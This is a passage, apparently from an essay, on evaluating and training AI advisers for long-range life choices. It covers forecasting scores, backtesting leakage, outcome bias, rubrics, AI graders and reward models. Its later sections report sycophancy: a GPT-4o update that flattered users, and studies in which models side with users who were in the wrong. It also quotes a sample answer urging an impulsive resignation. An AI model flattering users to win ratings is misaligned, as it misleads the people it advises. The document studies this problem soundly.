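| 4,000 | −12,000 | −17,600 | −23,200 |

The sign depends on the pay gap but not, within this range, on the dropout rate. A good adviser would therefore focus on finding out about pay. An evaluator could test for this by changing the wages in the question and checking whether the recommendation changes when the sign does.

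But the simulation can't establish what the pay gap will be. An evaluator can calculate how money saved at 30 grows by 60, but can't calculate in the same way how a nursing degree affects earnings at 50, let alone back pain or a sense of purpose. The evaluator has to take those effects from trials or records, and estimates from records are subject to confounding. If the evaluator assumes that nursing raises earnings, advice to become a nurse will score well in the simulation.

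Marriage is even harder to simulate because the result depends on two particular people, and nobody has an accepted formula for how their choices affect each other over thirty years. An evaluator could ask a language model to play both partners, but the simulation would then reflect what that model had learned about marriage. An adviser trained on similar text might score well because it shared the same mistakes. Simulation can still test the parts that involve arithmetic, such as whether a couple could afford to separate.

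### How well anyone can predict a life

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict a family's future from data about its past. Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results in 2020 as *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They gave 160 teams of researchers data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering the years from a child's birth to age 9. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The teams saw the real outcomes for only half of the families, and the organizers scored their predictions on others.

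The score was *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Complex machine learning models did little better than a simple formula with four variables.

An *R*² of 0.2 leaves a lot of uncertainty. If savings at 55 have a standard deviation of 200,000, a prediction that good would reduce the typical error only to about 179,000. A simulator should therefore produce a wide spread of lives for our office worker, because nobody has shown that one person's future can be predicted with confidence. The average effect of advice may still be easier to estimate than any one person's future.

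Later researchers disagree about how much better data would help. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the same long-running study and concluded that unpredictability should be expected in many such tasks, even with large datasets and complex algorithms. Germans Savcisens and colleagues had more success in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023). They used Danish records on the health, work and income of millions of people, and their model predicted who would die within four years more accurately than existing methods. The results are compatible because death within four years is a different outcome from a teenager's grades or a parent's job, but neither study tested predictions thirty years ahead.

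### Asking the adviser for forecasts

An evaluator can ask the adviser to forecast outcomes with dates and probabilities instead of building a simulator. For the nursing student, the adviser might give an 80 percent chance that she graduates by 2029, 70 percent that she is working as a nurse in 2031, and 60 percent that she is satisfied with her career in 2056. The evaluator can score the first two forecasts within five years.

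A common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes.

Suppose 75 of 100 students graduate. An adviser that gave every student an 80 percent chance of graduating would have an average squared error (Brier score) of 0.19, where lower is better. One that gave them all 60 percent would score 0.21. An adviser that gave 95 percent to 60 students, of whom 57 graduated, and 45 percent to the other 40, of whom 18 graduated, would score about 0.13. Comparing these scores with that of a simple forecast, such as last year's graduation rate, shows whether the adviser's forecasts add any information.

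An accurate forecast about one option doesn't guarantee good advice, because the advice depends on a comparison between options. An adviser might recommend nursing over an office job after forecasting that someone has a 60 percent chance of being satisfied as a nurse and a 50 percent chance in the office. If she becomes a nurse, nobody can score the forecast about the office. The forecast about nursing could be right and the advice still bad, if 70 percent of similar people would have been satisfied in the office. In a randomised trial, the evaluator can score the forecasts for both groups and check whether the adviser predicted the difference between them.

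### From short range to long range

An adviser that predicts graduation well may not predict careers well. Graduation by 2029 depends mostly on the student, her college and her money. Her position in 2056 also depends on wages, technology and government policy. Thousands of forecasts about nurses' pay could all fail if one government froze it, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

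In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored a rare set of old forecasts whose dates had passed. People had made them in 1988 and 1997, giving probabilities for events over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened on subjects where specialists had no advantage in short-range forecasts.

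This study gives some support for short-range tests. If an adviser can't beat a simple forecast over three years, there is little reason to trust it over thirty. But success over three years is weaker evidence about thirty, and the study can't show how much weaker for careers. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly and rarely, which gave the forecasters a better chance. Borders and nuclear weapons also provide few events to score, and none of those events resembles a young woman's choice of job.

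An evaluator should report accuracy separately for each subject and for forecasts of one, three and five years. It should also keep some questions private in case developers train on the results.

### Testing on the past

*Backtesting* avoids the wait by using old cases. The evaluator finds records of people who were 25 in 1996, shows the adviser only what was known about them then, and compares its advice or forecasts with their lives at 55 in 2026.

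But a current AI system has been trained on text about those thirty years, which may include what happened to nurses' pay, house prices and the firm where the worker had her job. *The Memorization Problem* (2025), by Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu, found that language models could recall exact economic figures from before the end of their training data. Telling the models to ignore later information didn't solve the problem, so their apparent forecasts may have been recalled rather than predicted.

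Removing a person's name only stops the adviser from recognising her. The adviser can still use its knowledge of the period, perhaps without mentioning it. Outcomes can also leak through the evaluator's materials. An evaluator who knows that a worker later hurt her back might mention an early back strain that a counsellor in 1996 would have left out. If the adviser can search the web, it may find pages written after the supposed date of the advice.

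The cleanest test uses events that happened after the model's training ended, but only months of results are available for a new model. An evaluator could instead train a model only on text written up to 1996, though that would test a different model from the one being evaluated. Using unpublished records makes it less likely that an individual's outcome was in the training data, but it does not remove the model's knowledge of history.

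Old randomised trials are more useful than single lives, because they show what happened under both choices. The evaluator could describe the two groups and ask the adviser which did better. The trial should be obscure, because an adviser asked about counselling for boys in 1930s Massachusetts might remember McCord's findings. A low score on a backtest is therefore more informative than a high one, which may reflect memory rather than good judgement.

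### Choosing between two advisers by their records

Suppose the worker follows one AI system's advice for years while a rival system also makes recommendations. An observer sees the results of the first system's advice, but not what the rival's would have led to, except where the two agreed. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) asks whether the observer can tell which system is better informed. Babichenko mainly discusses governments and oppositions, but also mentions major life decisions.

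Babichenko makes strong assumptions. The two agents face a long series of decisions, and one of them knows everything the other knows and more. This extra knowledge is worth at least some minimum amount in every decision. The result of each decision is known immediately. Both agents are strategic and care only about being picked as the better one, not about whether the decisions turn out well.

The paper concentrates on *scoring tests*, which give each round a number and pick a winner from the average. If both agents choose at the same time, one such test always finds the better-informed agent in the long run. When a choice leads to a result worth *u*, and there are *n* options, the score is

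- *u*, if both agents picked the same option
- −*u* / (*n* − 1), if they picked different ones

The decision-maker wins if the average is zero or more, and otherwise the rival wins. So the decision-maker tries to match the rival, and the rival tries to differ.

Suppose one of two options is worth 3 and the other 1. If the decision-maker knows which option is better, it can pick that one a quarter of the time and the worse one three-quarters of the time. The average score is then zero whatever the rival does, and the decision-maker wins. Now suppose the better option changes at random and only the rival knows which it is. The decision-maker can do no better than toss a coin. The rival names the worse option every time, so the average score is (−3 + 1) / 2 = −1 and the rival wins.

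The test identifies the better-informed agent, but it encourages poor recommendations and choices. In the first case, the decision-maker picks the worse option three times out of four, and in the second, the better-informed rival always recommends the worse option. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed agent and guarantee the decision-maker more than half of the achievable benefit; choosing by coin toss already achieves half.

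If one agent sees the other's choice before making its own, no scoring test works for every set of options. A test does work when one option has a known result, as a secure office job might, and the rival recommends first. The observer then scores only the rounds in which the decision-maker takes the risky option, by checking whether the rival's recommendation was right. If the decision-maker goes first, that test fails too, because a rival who knows the risky option was better can't prove it once the decision-maker has chosen the safe one.

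Honest agents can also be impossible to tell apart. In one of Babichenko's examples, the safe option is worth 2 and the risky one is worth 3 or 1. The decision-maker and the rival both recommend the safe option in a third of cases and the risky one in another third, where it succeeds 80 percent of the time. In the remaining third, the decision-maker chooses the safe option and the rival recommends the risky one. The rival knew better if the risky option would have succeeded in 80 percent of those cases, and the decision-maker did if it would have succeeded in 40 percent. The observed record is the same either way, however long it gets.

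An evaluator can ask both agents to forecast the result of whichever option is taken, and prefer the agent whose forecasts have smaller squared errors. Under Babichenko's assumptions, this selects the better-informed agent. The evaluator can also use more complicated tests, checking the agents only in occasional rounds and rewarding good results in the rest. These tests can nearly always identify the better-informed agent without harming most decisions.

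Neither approach removes the thirty-year delay. Babichenko expects late results to make the problem harder, though the paper doesn't prove it. Real advisers may each know things the other doesn't, in which case neither is better informed in the paper's sense. The paper's simplest remedy is to let both agents take turns making the decisions and compare the results. For career advice, that means randomly assigning each worker to one of the two advisers, and scoring both advisers' forecasts while the evaluator waits for the outcomes.

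## Grading the reasoning behind advice

An evaluator can score a forecast only once the outcome is known, but can read the advice as soon as the adviser gives it. *Process grading* means scoring the information, reasoning and stated uncertainty in advice without using its outcome.

### Good advice that ends badly

Suppose one adviser recommends a career in which 70 percent of people like our office worker would be satisfied at 55, and another recommends one in which 40 percent would. The first adviser is clearly better. But if each advises one worker, and the two outcomes are independent, only the first adviser's client will be satisfied 42 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.6), and only the second adviser's client 12 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.4). In the remaining 46 percent, both are satisfied or neither is. When only one client is satisfied, it is the worse adviser's client more than one time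 in five.

If 1,000 workers were randomly assigned to each adviser, luck would mostly cancel out. The case for process grading is therefore strongest when an evaluator has to judge a single answer or can't wait for a trial.

Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, makes a similar case about AI systems that sort insurance claims. The system must decide whether a claim needs a specialist before anyone knows whether the claimant will get worse or sue. If the insurer's records label a decision "correct" whenever the claim stayed cheap, a system's accuracy on those records partly measures luck. Helzner would keep measuring accuracy but also check whether the system weighs probabilities and consequences by a stated standard.

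### Outcome bias

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments on *outcome bias*, which is letting a decision's result affect how we judge it when the result adds no relevant information. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to go ahead with a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, though the doctor had the same information in both versions.

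Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher.

People judging a medical case may suspect that the doctor knew something the description left out, so another experiment used gambles with known odds. A man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300, and people rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30. They rated choosing the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even when he took the $200, their ratings depended on how the gamble would have turned out, at 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won.

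In the last experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing card decks for both of them, with a red card winning $20. In one version, the classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching made sense after a black card but not after a red one, because a red card suggests that the unknown deck has plenty of them. Of the students who read that the classmate won both times, and so had switched after a red card, 13 became more willing to let the classmate decide for them and 1 became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, and so had sensibly switched after a black card, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

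*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. This gap was larger than in the original experiment, but the two designs differ too much for a close comparison. Most participants thought outcomes should count, so many of them were applying a standard they accepted rather than making a mistake. The 44 people who thought outcomes shouldn't count still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

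Outcomes are sometimes informative. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew, if the judge can't find out directly, and that repeated results can correct an estimate of the odds. People run trials for the second reason. The first matters less when the evaluator has the whole conversation, so graders should finish scoring an answer before anyone tells them how the worker's life went.

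### A rubric for the nursing question

Suppose the worker gives two advisers the pay and fees from the earlier sums, and says that she wants more useful work and a flat by 35. The first adviser answers:

> Go for it! Nurses will always be in demand, and you'll earn far more than you do now. You obviously care about people, and life is too short for a job that bores you. Hand in your notice, apply this week, and in three years you'll be doing work you love.

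The second adviser answers:

> Nursing may suit you, but I wouldn't resign yet. On your figures you'd be 120,000 behind at 28 and wouldn't catch up until about 43, so a flat by 35 looks unlikely. That assumes nurses go on earning 8,000 more than you, which nobody can promise. How much have you saved, and could you live with night shifts? I'd suggest spending a few weekends as a care assistant first and looking at training that an employer pays for. If you get a place, you could ask for unpaid leave so you can return to your job if the first term goes badly.

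The evaluator gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on six criteria.

| Criterion | What earns 2 points | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts checked | Correct figures, with a source | 0 | 1 |
| Missing information requested | Questions whose answers could change the recommendation | 0 | 2 |
| Alternatives compared | The degree set against staying and at least one other route | 0 | 1 |
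| Uncertainty stated | What could prove wrong, and how likely that is | 0 | 1 |
| Reversibility considered | A cheap trial or a way back | 0 | 2 |
| Her own goals used | Both the useful work and the flat | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 1 | 9 |

The second answer loses points because the adviser relied on her figures without checking them, mentioned employer-funded training without comparing its cost, and didn't estimate how likely the pay gap is to last. The totals don't depend on whether either answer leads to thirty happy years or a bad back.

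### How a rubric can mislead

Adding up the points lets strengths offset a fatal mistake. Suppose nurses near her earn 34,000, not 38,000. The degree would then leave her 12,000 behind at 55, and a recommendation based on its financial benefits would be wrong. An answer that used the false figure but did everything else perfectly would still score 10 out of 12. An evaluator can prevent this by capping the total at, say, 4 whenever correcting an error would reverse the recommendation.

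An adviser can also earn points by adding a stock sentence about uncertainty to every answer and recommending the degree regardless. Helzner would ask whether its choices respond to changes in the probabilities and consequences. The evaluator can check by changing the wages in the question, as with the simulations, and then the woman's savings or health. If the recommendation never changes, the caveats had no influence on it. An adviser could pass this test and still be wrong if it consistently used a bad estimate of nurses' pay.

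The criteria may also be wrong. A nervous worker might do better with plain encouragement than with a list of risks. An evaluator could test this by randomly giving workers higher- or lower-scoring answers, provided both are acceptable, and comparing their later lives. Without such evidence, a high score means only that the advice meets the standard the evaluator chose.

### When experience teaches good judgement

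Somebody still has to decide whether an answer earns 1 point or 2. Experience doesn't always improve judgement, so even experienced careers counsellors may not grade well.

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting faulty intuitions, and Klein had studied the impressive ones of firefighters and nurses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment with reliable cues and enough opportunity to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision-making exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

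Nurses in intensive care for newborns can have both reliable cues and quick feedback. Some of the nurses Klein's colleagues studied recognised life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but interviews about particular cases revealed the cues, including some that were missing from the medical literature. A nurse who suspects an infection also soon learns whether she was right. Long-range political forecasters don't have reliable cues, and Kahneman and Klein report Philip Tetlock's finding that experienced experts were no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

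People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments where this happens *wicked*, and those where accurate feedback teaches people what they need to know *kind*. His example of a wicked environment is an early twentieth-century doctor who often correctly predicted which patients on a ward would soon develop typhoid. The doctor gave them the disease himself by examining their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and each new case made him more confident in his predictions.

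Careers counsellors work in a fairly wicked environment when their advice takes decades to play out. They may hear within a year that a client has enrolled, but they seldom learn how she is doing at 55 or how she would have done in the office job. Thank-you letters from clients can also mislead them, as the Cambridge-Somerville men's fond memories of their counsellors did. Feeling sure of their advice doesn't protect counsellors from error. As a young assessor in the Israeli army, Kahneman was convinced he could foresee how officer candidates would do, and he still felt this way after statistics showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

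Expertise also varies between tasks within one job. Kahneman and Klein describe a review by James Shanteau in which nurses, doctors and auditors appeared on both the list of professions with real expertise and the list of those without it. College admissions officers and personnel selectors, whose work is close to careers advice, appeared only on the second list. An evaluator should therefore divide the rubric among graders according to the feedback each has had. Someone who runs a nursing course can judge whether the fees are right and who tends to drop out, and a ward manager knows why new nurses leave. Neither has much basis for scoring a prediction of how satisfied the person advised will be at 55.

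Graders should also score each criterion separately and combine the scores with a fixed formula. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein discuss, Lewis Goldberg built a simple statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because the models applied the same weights every time.

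### Experts who preferred the AI's advice

In the first of two studies in *When AI Gives Advice*, 161 experts ranked AI answers above top-voted Reddit replies. The researchers found them through an online recruitment site and accepted people who said they worked as teachers, coaches, therapists, human resources staff or something similar. The researchers acknowledge that these people "may not technically be" experts. Each person rated and ranked unlabelled answers to two posts from a forum about self-discipline, typically spending about 21 minutes on all eight answers.

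The raters ranked the answers twice, first for overall effectiveness and then for how much the person would benefit from following the advice "over the next few months". The AI answers had a bigger lead on the second ranking. That ranking is an unchecked forecast, because the researchers didn't find out what happened to the people who had asked.

In the second study, 49 raters compared answers that a language model had revised. Revised Reddit replies came first for overall effectiveness, while revised GPT-4o answers came first for long-term benefit. Length may have affected the rankings. Reddit replies grew from about 113 words to 317 when the model revised them on its own. The versions that followed suggestions from the first study's raters stayed at about 120 words and came last in both rankings.

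These results are good evidence that people in advice-giving jobs find AI answers clearer, more supportive and better fitted to the person. Clarity matters because people are unlikely to follow advice they can't understand. The results don't show that people who follow the AI's advice become more disciplined. They are even weaker evidence about career advice, whose outcomes can take decades to appear. Someone who tries a new morning routine knows within weeks whether it works, so a coach has had some chance to learn what helps.

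### AI graders and shared errors

A language model can grade thousands of answers with the same rubric in an afternoon. But if it was trained on much the same text as the adviser, it may approve the adviser's mistakes. For example, a grader that learned the same rule of thumb as GPT-5.2 would probably rate halving spending after a job loss as prudent, even for someone with plenty of savings.

Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 20 of an adviser's 100 answers contain a serious error, and each grader misses one error in five.

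| | Errors missed by one grader | Errors missed by both of two graders |
|---|---|---|
| The graders' mistakes are unrelated | 4 | 0.8 |
| Half the errors come from a false belief that all three models share | 12 | 10.4 |

In the bottom row, the graders miss all 10 errors that come from the shared belief, and the second grader is almost useless.

Real models do share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Models can also favour their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models better at recognising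 their own summaries also favoured them more strongly. Neither paper tested life advice, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

Agreement between graders is weak evidence that they are right. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecast that nobody can check until 2040. One AI system estimated the probability at 7 percent and a rival system at 8.8 percent, while a skilled human forecaster estimated 5 to 10 percent. These estimates are close, but all three forecasters could have relied on the same public information and missed the same thing.

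An evaluator can reduce the risk by giving the grader a calculator and sources such as the colleges' fee pages and official wage figures, so that it doesn't rely on memory. The evaluator can also plant known mistakes in some answers and count how many the grader finds, though this tests only for mistakes that somebody has thought of. People should regrade a random sample of answers, including some that every AI grader rated highly. Grading old and new answers together corrects for a change of grader, but it can't reveal an error that all the graders share.

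### Leaving the judgement to a later evaluator

Graders in 2036 may know better than any available now. One proposal for using their judgement has three steps:

1. Store the question and the adviser's complete answer today.
2. Agree that the most trusted AI evaluator will grade the answer in ten years, or as soon as one meets a standard of trust fixed in advance.
3. Until then, have forecasters predict the grade, and use their predictions to choose between advisers.

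Suppose the forecasters expect the first nursing answer to get 40 out of 100 and the second to get 75. A developer could prefer the second adviser immediately. If the grades in 2036 turn out to be 55 and 70, the forecasts were off by 15 and 5 points, and the evaluator can give more weight next time to the forecasters who came closest. The later evaluator could save money by grading only a random tenth of the stored answers, as long as nobody knows in advance which ones.

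Researchers have tried something similar with factual questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions and determine the answers several months later, when the agents could look up what had happened. An evaluator grading the nursing answer in 2036 could look up ten years of nurses' pay and any trial results so far, but the worker would be only 35.

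The most serious objection is that nobody can check the later evaluator either. It may be more persuasive than today's graders without being more accurate, and if developers train it on text written by earlier models, it may inherit their mistakes. The forecasters would then score well by predicting those mistakes. Hindsight would also affect its grades. Baron and Hershey cite an experiment by Baruch Fischhoff in which people who knew how something had turned out overestimated how likely it had seemed beforehand. As in backtesting, an AI evaluator can't reliably ignore what it knows, so it might grade a lucky answer too highly.

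Supporters can reply that the later evaluator only needs to be better than the graders available today, and that people can check this before relying on it. People could test the evaluator on randomised trials with unpublished results and compare its record with those of human experts and older models. They could also use evaluators from several developers and publish the disagreements. People already rely on human experts whose long-range judgement nobody has tested this way.

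If an evaluator has correctly picked the better advice in twenty old trials, its opinion on similar advice deserves some weight on questions that later evidence can settle. But that record is little help in judging whether the person advised should have valued useful work above a flat, because no trial can answer that. Deferred grades are therefore most useful for checking the factual parts of advice, and the evaluator should publish them separately from any grade for the values behind it.

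### Results that will never arrive

A single answer usually contains claims of several kinds, and the evaluator should sort them before choosing how to grade each one.

| Claim in the advice | When anyone can check it | How |
|---|---|---|
| She can cope with the work on a ward | Within weeks | A trial period as a care assistant |
| She will graduate | 2029 | College records |
| Nurses will still earn 8,000 more than she does now | Any year | Wage statistics |
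| The advice leaves people like her better off at 55, on average | 2056 | A randomised trial |
| She herself will be better off than if she had stayed | Never | Nobody can observe both lives |
| Useful work matters more than owning a flat | Never | It is a question of values |

For the first four, evaluators can use process grading until the result arrives, then use the result to check how well the graders judged. Advisers can make more of their advice checkable by attaching predictions to it or by asking the worker to report back after six weeks.

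For the last two, the graders will never see a result that could correct them. They can still check whether the adviser admitted that it couldn't know how her other life would have gone, and whether it left the choice between the flat and the work to her. If they disagree about which she should have chosen, the evaluator should publish the spread of their grades, because an average of 5 out of 10 could come from graders who all gave 5 or from a panel split between 1 and 9.

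## Training an adviser before outcomes are known

When graders disagree about the nursing question, an evaluator can publish the spread of their grades, but a developer training a model has to push it towards one answer. Learning from how people's lives turned out would be slow and unreliable, even with perfect records. A developer would have to wait until 2056, for example, to look up what advisers told workers in 2026 and train a new model to answer more like the advisers whose clients did well.

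### Late outcomes as training labels

In training, a *label* marks which of two answers the model should move towards. Suppose one answer to the nursing question is better than another by 0.05 standard deviations of the final outcome, and two comparable workers each follow one of them. Measured in standard deviations, the first worker's outcome is 0.05 + *e*<sub>1</sub> and the second's is *e*<sub>2</sub>. The terms *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> stand for everything else in the two lives, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The better answer gets the better outcome when

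0.05 + *e*<sub>1</sub> − *e*<sub>2</sub> > 0

If the two lives are independent, *e*<sub>1</sub> − *e*<sub>2</sub> has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41. The chance is therefore

Φ(0.05 / √2) = Φ(0.035) ≈ 0.514

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. The better answer has the better outcome 51.4 percent of the time, so the label is wrong in 48.6 percent of pairs.

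Errors like these cancel out over enough pairs. A developer would need about 9,900 pairs to establish which answer was better with 80 percent power, the standard used earlier for trials. Comparing average outcomes would take only 6,280 people per answer, because a label records who did better but not by how much. By contrast, if raters prefer one answer to another 70 percent of the time, about 50 pairs are enough to establish that preference.

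A company with hundreds of millions of users might find 9,900 pairs. But the calculation assumed that both workers did as the adviser suggested. If only 16 percent of people change what they do because of the answers, the better answer wins 50.2 percent of the time and the developer needs about 385,000 pairs. The developer would also have to randomise the answers, because more data would not remove confounding, and would still have to wait until 2056 for the labels.

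### Which conversation deserves the credit

A worker who consults an adviser once a week from age 25 to 55 has about 1,560 conversations with it and makes thousands of other choices without it. The developer has only one outcome, at the end, to use in deciding which answers to reinforce. Rewarding all 1,560 conversations because she ended up happy would reinforce the bad advice along with the good. Across a very large number of lives, the bad advice would turn up only slightly more often in the unhappy ones.

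Researchers who train AI systems on long tasks often use a second model, called a *critic*, to spread the credit. The critic predicts the final result from the situation so far, and each step earns the change in that prediction. The nurse's career might look like this:

| Event | Predicted chance of a satisfying career at 55 | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Before she asks | 50% | |
| She takes the degree, as the adviser suggested | 56% | +6 |
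| At 34 she takes on more night shifts, as the adviser suggested | 51% | −5 |
| At 41 a new manager reorganises the ward | 68% | +17 |
| At 55 she is satisfied | 100% | +32 |

The credits add up to the 50-point difference between the first prediction and the result. The advice about night shifts loses credit even though her career went well, and the manager's 17 points don't go to the adviser.

All of this depends on the critic being right about small differences early on, where critics do worst. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested critics on AI agents doing household tasks in a text simulation and shopping on a simulated website. They returned to the same point in a task, tried several actions, and ran the task to the end several times after each one to see which worked best. The critic ranked pairs of actions fairly well near the end of a task, but its rankings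 were close to chance far from the end.

To fix this, the researchers had the critic predict success directly, and they gave its credits less weight whenever its predictions were poor. This raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points over the methods they compared it with. They could check the critic because they could restart a task from any point. A nurse's career can't be restarted at 34 to try the day shift, so a critic for careers would have to learn from other people's lives, and those comparisons would be confounded.

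### Immediate ratings

Developers mostly avoid these problems by using immediate ratings. In preference training, the developer uses raters' choices to fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score *r* so that

probability that a rater prefers answer 1 = *e*<sup>*r*<sub>1</sub></sup> / (*e*<sup>*r*<sub>1</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*r*<sub>2</sub></sup>)

If 73 percent of raters prefer "Go for it!" to a cautious answer, "Go for it!" scores 1 point higher. The developer then adjusts the adviser to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If raters like hearing that they are right, the adviser will learn to tell them they are.

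OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the 27th it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

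The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This was the company's own early assessment and included no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the clicks. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, gives a simpler explanation, that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

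The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because users liked it. It has since promised to let concerns like these block a release even when the metrics look good. Users and staff noticed the flattery within days because they could see it in the model's replies. If an adviser recommended expensive degrees slightly too often, the fault could go unnoticed for years.

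### Flattering advice under test

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common this behaviour is and how it affects people. They gave 11 models 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, and the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 48 percent more often than human advisers did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged against the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent. In one example described by The Decoder, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

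These rates probably overstate the gap somewhat. They count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, about 885 of the 3,027 answers to ordinary requests for a typical model. The researchers also picked only forum posts that the community had voted against, so the human rate for those posts was necessarily zero and the models could not score below it. The researchers found similar results when they asked other people to judge the posts.

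They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read an AI reply that either flattered them by taking their side or disapproved. In the third, people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had set to respond in one of these two ways. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version on seven-point scales.

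| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI (801) | Live chat about a real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Training a model on the third row would move it in the direction that the first two rows suggest is harmful. Many readers described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". People thought less of a reply when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 50 percent of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who had read a disapproving one.

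Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply for comparison because people tended to read attempts at neutrality as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from the effect of criticism rather than flattery. They measured people's intentions minutes after the reply, not whether anyone made up with a friend. In a preprint with the same title that reported two of the experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they kept to fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing people, and nobody in these studies was deciding whether to leave a job. The researchers didn't train a model on the ratings, so their suggestion that such ratings have already made models more flattering is an inference, though the GPT-4o episode is consistent with it.

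### Showing raters what happens next

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting the rating later, after a simulated outcome. Someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to predict how it will turn out, and the adviser has just influenced that prediction. The researchers contrast two quantities:

- The *foresight value* is the benefit the user expects, given what she believes after the conversation.
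- The *hindsight value* is the benefit that a separate simulator expects from the choice she goes on to make.

Suppose half of all workers like ours would be satisfied as nurses. After a frank answer, our worker puts her chance of being satisfied at 50 percent, and after a glowing one, at 90 percent. If she enrols either way, an immediate rating will favour the glowing answer. The simulator isn't given the conversation, so she ends up satisfied in half of its runs after either answer, and the exaggeration doesn't raise the hindsight rating. An answer can get a better hindsight rating only by leading her to a better choice.

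Their proof concerns how far ahead the simulation has to run. Let each period's benefit lie between *a* and *b*, and let benefits count for less the later they come, by a factor *γ* per period. If the rater sees *N* periods, the estimated difference between two advisers is within

*γ*<sup>*N*+1</sup> (*b* − *a*) / (1 − *γ*)

of the true difference. This limit shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, but slowly for a career. With yearly benefits from 0 to 1 and *γ* = 0.95, the largest possible difference is 20. After five simulated years the limit is still 14.7, and after thirty it is 4.1. The formula also takes the simulated years to be accurate.

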